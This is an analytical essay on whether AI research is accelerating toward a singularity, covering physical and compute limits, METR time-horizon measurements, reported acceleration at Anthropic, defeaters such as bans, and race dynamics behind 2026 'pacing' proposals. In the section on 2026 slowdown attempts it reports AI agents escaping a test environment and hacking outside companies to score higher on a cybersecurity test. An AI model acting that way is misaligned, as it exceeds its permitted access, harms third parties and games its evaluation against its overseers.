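A loop with short rounds would still run into physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly estimates how far away those limits are, leaving aside regulation and other human constraints.

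| Source of progress | Possible improvement | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About a trillion times | 40 |
| Energy efficiency of chips, with current technology | About 200 times | 8 |
| Energy efficiency of chips, up to Landauer's limit | About 3 million times | 21 |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | About 300,000 times | 18 |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | About a billion times more | 30 more |

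The chip estimate has the firmest basis. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and it allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If a simple calculation erases about ten bits, a chip could do at most 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, compared with about 10^13 in early 2025. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might get past this limit, but nobody has built a practical computer that way.

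The software estimate is much weaker. It assumes that a person's brain does about 10^24 calculations while learning over a lifetime, and that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29. If the calculations are equally useful, software could become 100,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. Forethought then multiplies that by between 10,000 and 10 billion to allow for improvements on the brain, such as better teaching material and much more study. The result ranges from a billion to a quadrillion, and the trillion is its geometric midpoint. Nobody has a good way to compare a calculation in a brain with one on a chip.

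Even so, a ceiling and a minimum generation time affect the loop differently. If software had room for a trillionfold improvement, it would use up all 40 doublings about a ten-thousandth of a second before month 48 in the example without a minimum. With a one-month minimum, it would take until month 81. The minimum would therefore slow the loop long before physical limits did.

A shortage of computing power also limits the speed of progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a model in which labour and computing power are mild complements and the stock of chips is fixed. In this model, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That rules out an asymptote but still allows about 30 years of progress in one year.

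Data are limited in kind as well as quantity. They include little of what people know but rarely put into words, and even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments to learn facts that no one has recorded.

Money might be the nearest limit. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) models the growth of capability together with the growth of the capital that pays for it. In its equation, capital can become infinite at a finite date only if returns to capital are increasing, so that doubling the capital more than doubles the amount available for reinvestment. Capital also has to start above a critical level, or depreciation and running costs cancel the gains. With constant returns, capital grows exponentially at best, and with diminishing returns it levels off.

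Spending on AI hardware has been growing faster than any such loop could finance for long. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that it grew roughly 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. If spending started at half a per cent of world output and kept growing at that rate while the economy stood still, it would exceed all of world output in less than six years. To sustain that growth, AI would have to enlarge the economy very quickly, and until it did, investors would have to supply the money.

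### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion with a minimum generation time and a ceiling on capability could plausibly go through four phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, making growth super-exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches its ceiling, so the last part of the curve looks like an ordinary S-curve.

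A hyperbola could fit the second phase very well. It would stop fitting afterwards, as the population formula did when birth rates fell. But world population growth then slowed, while AI progress would continue at the highest speed it had reached. This assumes that each round improves AI by about the same percentage. If the gains shrank, growth could slow before the rounds reached their minimum length.

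How dramatic the explosion is depends on the gap between the two speeds and on the distance to the ceiling. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress would then accelerate further, at least for a time. These figures are the researchers' judgements, based on thin data and their own adjustments for computing bottlenecks and smarter AI, so the ranges are more informative than the medians.

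A singularity-like transition doesn't need an asymptote, or even lasting acceleration. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the curve otherwise kept its shape, each year would bring a decade of progress. Genewein and colleagues multiply recent annual gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from better algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold a year. Ten more years of ordinary exponential growth at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion. They caution that capability might grow much more slowly than computing power, since each further step could require exponentially more of it.

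Proving that infinity is impossible is therefore only weak evidence against a transition. A limit close to where AI is now would be stronger evidence. If the ceiling in the example were eight times the starting level, growth would be over by month 42. If rounds could never be shorter than a year, progress would only double in speed. A severe shortage of computing power for experiments could have a similar effect, and so could an r far enough below 1 for the first burst of progress to fade quickly. Slow laboratories, factories or regulators could hold technology back even if AI improved quickly. Physics gives little reason to expect a ceiling that low, so a sceptic has to look for these limits in how people and machines do research.

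## Do the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show the acceleration the argument needs?

If AI research has begun to speed itself up, each doubling of progress should take less time than the one before. The argument therefore needs doubling times that shrink repeatedly, in several measures that don't share the same weaknesses. Fast growth alone isn't enough, because a quantity that keeps doubling every four months is only growing exponentially, and a single speed-up could come from one good invention.

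The measurements of 2025 and 2026 do not show the acceleration the argument needs, although they are also evidence against slow progress. AI has improved very quickly on tasks with checkable answers, and the pace has picked up at least once, and perhaps twice, since 2023. It is much less clear whether the pace is still picking up. Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed, and AI has had little effect on economic output.

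### Tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus, who found the wartime break in the growth of computing, also worked out what economic statistics should look like as a singularity approaches. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he argues that the outcome depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, businesses spend a growing share of their budgets on it as it gets cheaper, and the growth rate of the whole economy moves towards that of computing. For example, if computing grows by 20 per cent a year and everything else by 2 per cent, output grows by 2.9 per cent a year when computing has a weight of 5 per cent in production, and by 11 per cent when it has a weight of 50 per cent. If computing can't replace other inputs, its share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, and the slow-growing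 inputs limit the growth of the whole economy.

Nordhaus applied seven tests, mostly to American data. He checked, for instance, whether productivity and wages were growing faster and whether the prices of capital goods were falling faster. Only two tests were positive. Capital's share of income had risen, and so had the share of information technology in the capital stock. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

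His data predate ChatGPT. The second positive test would probably look stronger today, because data centre construction is on course to be one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. The result of the productivity test has changed less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3 per cent so far, or about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

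Part of the reason is how statisticians count output. When an American company buys a chip made in Taiwan, investment rises by the price of the chip, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract. The purchase adds nothing to American output until the company uses the chip to produce something, and most of the spending in this boom is on imports.

The more important reason is that tasks AI can't do hold back the economy just as they hold back research. If AI did 10 per cent of all work instantly, the economy could produce at most 11 per cent more. If it did 90 per cent, the economy could produce up to ten times as much. AI could therefore improve enormously while automating the first tenth of the economy and raise output only slightly, though the same improvement later could raise it much more.

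So flat productivity isn't good evidence that AI has stopped accelerating, nor is it evidence of a coming transition, since productivity would also be flat if AI never mattered much to the economy. Getting an early answer requires measuring AI itself.

### Faster since 2024, but still getting faster?

The best-known series is METR's time horizon, which rates AI systems by the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts its doubling time at about 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 public models could handle tasks that take people several working days.

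Whether 110 days is an acceleration depends on which earlier figure it is compared with. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave doubling times for three periods, calculated with both its original tasks and an expanded set.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
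| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both columns show faster progress in recent years. But the November figure is shorter than the 131 days for the period since 2023 and longer than the 89 days for the period since 2024. The choice of tasks alone moved the last figure by 20 days, about as large as the change an observer would look for. The series is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but it provides little evidence that doubling times have kept shrinking since then.

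An earlier comparison also found only a moderate speed-up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in August 2025 that the doubling time was about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to then. He had thought a much larger jump was quite possible in 2025 because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, but it hadn't happened.

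The individual horizons are also very uncertain. Of the 228 tasks in the expanded set, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. That interval spans about two doublings, or more than seven months of progress at the November pace.

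METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with various assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. Errors in human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. This makes sense because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. But an error that grew with task length would change the slope. If METR had hired better people for the harder tasks, for example, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

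A tenfold increase in time horizon may also take more improvement at some points on the scale than at others. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks took humans with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A system could therefore go from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to five hours. The frontier crossed this range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Some of the speed-up in that period may therefore come from the scale rather than from faster improvement. By the same reasoning, later models would have had to improve faster to keep the doubling time constant, so a steady trend since then could hide some acceleration.

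Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, including a hyperbola, on four measures of AI capabilities: the time horizon, a general index of benchmark results, an index of mathematics tests and a programming test called WeirdML. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of each series and checked how well it predicted the following months.

Three of the four measures had sped up. Two straight lines best described progress on each index's scale (logarithmic for the time horizon), one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, brought a one-off jump, and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. WeirdML showed no speed-up. This may be because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers hadn't trained for,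 but its record before reasoning models was also short.

A pair of straight lines means that growth changed from one steady pace to a faster one. This is more like the change from mechanical to electronic computers than like a hyperbola. Epoch AI couldn't rule out curves that keep steepening, because several of them predicted almost as well as the two lines. The three measures that sped up are also less independent than they look, since all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

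In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI has a scale on which equal steps represent equal improvements. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. If Lewis is right, a change in the growth rate of a score may reflect the test as much as the models. Hours of human work are a more meaningful measure than most scores, but Fithian's result suggests that they have the same problem.

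### Twice as fast at Anthropic

A second speed-up would be much stronger evidence of a feedback loop, especially if AI had caused it. The most likely case is the doubling of pace at Anthropic, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines using unusually deep access to the company's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the doubling is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the pace of that period. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

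This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. But outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The published case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared in 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting speed-up depends on models Anthropic hasn't released.

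The baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes the arrival of reasoning models, so its average combines the old pace with the new one. Some of the later doubling could therefore be the first speed-up counted again. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the baseline as only the twelve months before October 2025, which would reduce this double counting. Either way, METR compared only two periods, which can show that the pace rose but not that it keeps rising.

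Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, also estimates how much AI must be helping researchers. A model's effective computing power is its training computation multiplied by the quality of its software, so the two growth rates add together. If software used to provide half to two-thirds of the growth, it now has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total growth rate to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. If labour and experiments contribute equally to better software, labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's estimate rises to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

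Cotra considers this alarming, because AI already does so much of the work. But in the same calculation, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace, because the other inputs hold progress back so strongly. The human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so progress would slow again if models stopped getting more useful to researchers.

Gains in one kind of work can also overstate the overall gain in research. Kwa, another METR researcher, has examined this problem for programming. If coding made up half the work, even instant coding would at most double the number of finished projects. A company might use the extra code to test more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

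Progress is limited partly by the computing power available for experiments, and growth in computing power has slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The doubling time has therefore lengthened from less than five months to nine, whereas a feedback loop through hardware would shorten it. The slowdown makes the software results more impressive, because a surge in chip production can't explain them. Capacity to run AI agents grew an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, faster than total computing power, although Epoch AI expects that pace to slow.

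AI might get around a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal*, with eight open-ended tasks in AI research. A model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent always ran them, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts.

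That is a demanding comparison, and the result bears directly on the computing bottleneck, because a laboratory that needs less than half as much computing power for the same findings is in much the same position as one that has doubled its chips for experiments. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every three months between December 2025 and October 2026, but about three doublings on eight tasks is too short a record to show whether the doubling time is shrinking.

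### Work without an answer key

Most research can't be scored automatically, because somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking and whether the answers are good. A model could therefore improve quickly on METR's main tasks while people still have to do the work that limits progress.

METR has started to test such judgement. It asked models to design evaluations of AI, which its researchers then graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the designs was useful to the researchers, and that the models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. There are too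 few tasks of this kind to tell how fast the models are improving at them.

Opus 5.5 therefore chose experiments better than experts did, but its ability to design evaluations was only borderline. These results are compatible if finding an efficient way to reach a given goal is easier than judging which goal is worth pursuing.

Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models real tasks from the organisation and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though the two score about the same on Epoch AI's general index. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the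 most important findings. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models worked at the level of a contractor.

Two models with nearly the same benchmark score can be 17 points apart at real work. That lesson will last longer than the grades themselves, which describe the autumn of 2026 and will soon be out of date. Any acceleration in the work that matters might therefore be larger or smaller than the acceleration in the index.

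Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with what METR's trend would suggest for similar models. At an 80 per cent success rate, Google's models could handle real tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's about 16. The estimates based on METR's chart were roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

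Slow growth in the horizon counts against acceleration, though four months at one company is very little data. Employees may also give their AI systems harder tasks as the systems improve, which would hold the measured horizon down. A low horizon doesn't count against acceleration by itself, because a quantity can start low and still grow faster and faster.

METR (2026) found the same unevenness in Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The standard model of an intelligence explosion assumes full automation. People still do part of the work today, so current measurements can't directly show what the loop would do without people.

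### How late could an observer notice?

Better data would help, but even perfect data might not give much warning. Li and colleagues calculated how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth in their random version of the standard model. They made the observer's task as easy as possible. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives, and knows both the starting rate and exactly how quickly improvements would accelerate in an explosion. The observer has to decide between the two possibilities with at most a 5 per cent chance of error.

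The answer depends on the size of the improvements. The table uses the same central values as the 17-month calculation.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average wait for a verdict | Pace by then, compared with the start | Average time left until the model's infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times | 10 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months |
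| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 90 times | 0.28 months |

If progress comes in many small steps, the observer finds out after about half a year, when progress is still less than twice as fast as at the start. If it comes in tenfold leaps, the observer finds out about eight days before the model reaches infinity.

Improvements arrive at random intervals, so a few short gaps in a row could be luck. If each improvement is 1 per cent, the next arrives only about 0.4 per cent sooner, and an observer needs 130 of them to detect the acceleration. These accumulate quickly, because they arrive at a rate of about 15 a month at first. If each improvement is tenfold, the next arrives about 2.5 times as fast, so five are enough. But the first takes 15 months on average, and the explosion is nearly over by the time the fifth arrives.

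Li and colleagues stress that these figures are not forecasts. A real process would have delays, which rule out the infinity, and limits that the model leaves out. A real observer would also do worse than the ideal one, and would probably need to observe about 1.6 times as many improvements if the starting rate were unknown. The test also assumes that any acceleration began at the start of the record, but it could begin at any time. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would reliably reveal it.

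The public is closer to the bad end of the table than the companies are, because a laboratory sees hundreds of small improvements to its software while outsiders see a handful of new models a year. METR's January trend relied on 11 record-setting models. Combining many small improvements into a few releases loses information about their timing that no statistical method can recover from the releases alone.

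Some of that information could be made public without revealing how the improvements work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to computing instead of salaries. The second measure applies one of Nordhaus's tests to a single company. If AI were replacing researchers, that share should rise long before any effect appeared in national statistics, although it would also rise if chips became more expensive.

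## What could stop the transition, and would people choose to?

Even if AI research has begun to speed itself up, people or a disaster could still stop it. The argument for near-inevitability assumes that neither will. No growth curve can support that assumption, because whether it holds depends on wars, accidents and people's decisions.

### Four kinds of defeater

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers argues that superintelligence will arrive within centuries "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops people or machines from building more intelligent systems when they can already do so. He doesn't count everything that could prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because then the claim would be nearly empty.

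If they lack the ability, the argument fails for other reasons. Improvements might shrink from one generation to the next, as in a loop with r below 1. Chalmers calls this a structural obstacle. Or machines might become far better at programming without becoming much better at science or anything else people care about, which he calls a correlation obstacle.

He divides defeaters into situational ones, where circumstances get in the way, and motivational ones, where people or machines don't want to go on.

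| Defeater | Example | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster (situational) | A nuclear war destroys the chip factories | Until industry recovers, or for ever if humanity dies out |
| Lack of resources (situational) | Investors stop paying for data centres | Until money or energy becomes available again |
| Disinclination (motivational) | Researchers no longer want to build more capable AI | As long as nearly everyone able to build it feels that way |
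| Active prevention (motivational) | Governments forbid large training runs | As long as they can enforce the ban |

Most of these would only delay a transition. Heinlein saw atomic war, which belongs in the first row, as the alternative to rapid progress, but even he expected a renaissance afterwards.

The transition could also stop if an AI system smarter than people declined to build a successor, either because its designers made it that way or because it realised that a successor would not serve its interests. Chalmers thinks a single system eager to build successors may be enough to continue the transition if it comes first, but other advanced systems might be able to control it if it comes later.

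Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. He also doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely.

### How long could a ban last?

If a worldwide ban on more capable AI had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have an even chance of surviving 34 years and a 13 per cent chance of surviving a century. It would need an annual risk of collapse below 0.7 per cent to have an even chance of lasting a century.

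These figures seem to support Chalmers's doubt, but they assume that the annual risk of failure stays constant. If it started at 2 per cent and halved every 20 years, as inspectors gained experience and rivals came to trust each other, the ban would have about a 56 per cent chance of lasting for ever. So even over a long future, whether a ban fails depends on whether enforcement gets easier or harder.

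Enforcing a ban on AI would probably get harder over time. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years. That many chips would be much easier to hide, so a lasting ban would have to slow research on algorithms as well as limit training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would do both. People could keep using today's safe AI systems, and inspectors would check compliance because the two countries don't trust each other.

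Even this agreement is meant to end once AI development can continue safely. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare. If these plans worked as intended, they would make a transition later and safer but wouldn't prevent it.

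### Vinge's competition argument

Vinge thought nobody could even delay the transition, because a country that banned advances in automation would only let others gain the economic and military advantages first. In his 1993 essay, available online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

Vinge applied this only to prevention by choice, and accepted that the singularity might be impossible. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, a minority of researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed. If so, the computers of the time might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. He thought hardware progress might then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers couldn't automate the design work needed to continue it. This would bring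 a golden age, but progress would end.

When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they reasoned much as Vinge had. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

The argument is strong against a country that stops alone, weaker against countries that stop together, and weaker still if they are all afraid. The table ranks the outcomes for one of two rivals, with 4 as the best.

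| What happens | If winning the race is a prize | If winning the race is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 1 | 1 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In the last column, each side prefers to hold back if the other does. If we treat the ranks as amounts of value, and q is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 1 + 3q on average and racing is worth 2 + q, so holding back is better if q is above one half.

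Governments in deadly fear of superhuman AI would be in the last column. They might still race, but only because they expected others to. A treaty with inspections could change that expectation, so Vinge's conclusion also depends on assuming that nobody could check whether rivals had stopped. All this applies only to leaders who are afraid. Those who think they can control what they build are still in the middle column.

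### Technologies that states have held back

Countries have sometimes held back from technologies they could have pursued. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than half a century later, nine have them, although dozens could afford to build them. South Africa made six bombs and then dismantled them. Also in 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. Their agreement helped to end Project Orion, an American plan for a spacecraft propelled by nuclear bombs and one of the few designs that might have revived Stine's speed curve.

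Biological weapons fit Vinge's argument better. The 1972 treaty that banned them did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

But treaties against nuclear weapons limited the spread of weapons that already existed. They didn't prevent the first bomb, which the United States built because it feared that Germany would build one first. A singularity-like transition might need only one successful developer, so the better comparison is with technologies that nobody has ever used, such as human cloning. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys in 2017, but many countries have banned the cloning of people, and no one has credibly reported a human clone. However, a country gains no wealth or military power from cloning people, so competition has put little pressure on the bans.

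States have therefore restrained existing technologies that bring large advantages, and prevented the first use of one that brings hardly any. There is no clear case of states preventing the first use of a technology that rivals badly wanted and knew how to build. The sample is biased, though, because people rarely remember technologies that nobody built.

Like nuclear weapons, AI depends on scarce equipment. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide. But the same chips also run ordinary businesses and hospitals, so a ban would cost much more than a ban on bombs. A thief can also copy a finished model, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

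### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One frightening incident led to a pause that years of warnings had not brought about, which gives some support to Chalmers's idea that people may become less willing to continue as the transition gets closer.

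A week later, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Mowshowitz stresses that they wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

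The signatories describe the pressure much as Vinge did, and they feel it themselves. But they treat it as a problem that governments could solve with the right tools, while Vinge thought it made the outcome certain.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress. Under its proposal, companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, then companies in democracies would coordinate their pace with government help, and finally democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. In the competition argument, outside evaluators raise q by letting rivals see whether a company is keeping its promises.

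Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes more concrete measures. Anthropic postponed by at least six weeks the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. But he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

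*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, estimates how much time these measures would gain. So does *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Both use models by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

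| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all office work | 126 days |

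The six-week postponement has so little effect because research continues in the meantime, and the company can use what it learns when training starts. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, and calls the estimates for the longer wait highly uncertain. Still, the true figure would have to be far larger to matter much.

A waiting period does more because it applies to every round of the feedback loop. It works like the deployment delay in Li and colleagues' model. That delay rules out a vertical asymptote but still allows enormous growth. Gould and Bostock add that the effect is modest partly because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

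The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day promise absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but now thinks the proposal is closer to 85.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week pause very substantial. He writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This partly confirms Vinge's argument, because competition limited how much time Anthropic was willing to give up alone, though it didn't force the company to go as fast as it could.

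One reader's comment under that post explains why a worried company might still not stop. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if they build it first, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. They would then expect stopping alone to make the outcome worse. But every company can believe this about itself, and they can't all be right. If they all race for this reason, the result may be worse than any of them expects, and a joint slowdown might be better for everyone.

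Readers also asked whether the postponement was real. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Rivals who can't tell whether a postponement is real have little reason to slow down in response.

OpenAI has also accepted that AI development may have to slow down. It endorsed the employees' statement in July. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, it wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. According to Axios, Altman said on a podcast that progress might need to slow to give society time to adapt to new capabilities.

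These statements count only weakly against Vinge's argument, because they concern a slowdown that might be needed later and require no sacrifice from OpenAI now. They would raise q only if rivals believed them, so outside evaluators who can check a company's actions matter more.

None of these statements and measures commits a company to stop if others don't. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused the deal, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing the lead. So he and Amodei both accept that competition makes a long slowdown by one country impractical. They disagree about how much time safety requires and whether to get it through a pause.

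### Can a forecast make itself come true?

Fisher and Severini blame part of the competition on the forecasts themselves. They distinguish two groups of people who expect AI to transform society. "Strong transformationalists", such as Vinge and Kurzweil, consider the transformation inevitable. "Weak transformationalists", such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider it likely if technological trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.

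They argue that both groups depend on a contested reading of history. Anyone who expects a transformation must believe that machines can be intelligent, that patterns from the distant past still apply, and that new ideas will overcome obstacles faster than obstacles accumulate. They think technical knowledge of AI can't settle these questions. They also suspect that strong beliefs influence cautious forecasts. In 2014 Bostrom based his expectations on surveys of experts, but about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveyors. Many of them may have attended because they already expected a transformation.

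Sceptics who rely on favourite curves have the same problem. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet in America and expected use to level off at around 72 per cent of the population, but it has since passed 90 per cent.

Fisher and Severini are right that historical curves need interpretation, but they go too far in suggesting that the main questions may never have full answers. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's worry that systems trained on human behaviour will not outperform people. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so they can outperform people in at least one field. Researchers can also measure how hard ideas are to find, although estimates of r are still rough.

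Their more original point is that belief in inevitability reinforces itself. Leaders who think somebody will certainly build transformative AI have a strong reason to build it first, and their efforts make its arrival more likely. They argue that if such AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

The table of rivals shows how this could happen. When winning is dangerous, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. A confident forecast that everyone will race lowers a country's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back, and once that estimate falls below one half, racing becomes the better choice. Two countries that would both have preferred to hold back may then race because they believed the forecast.

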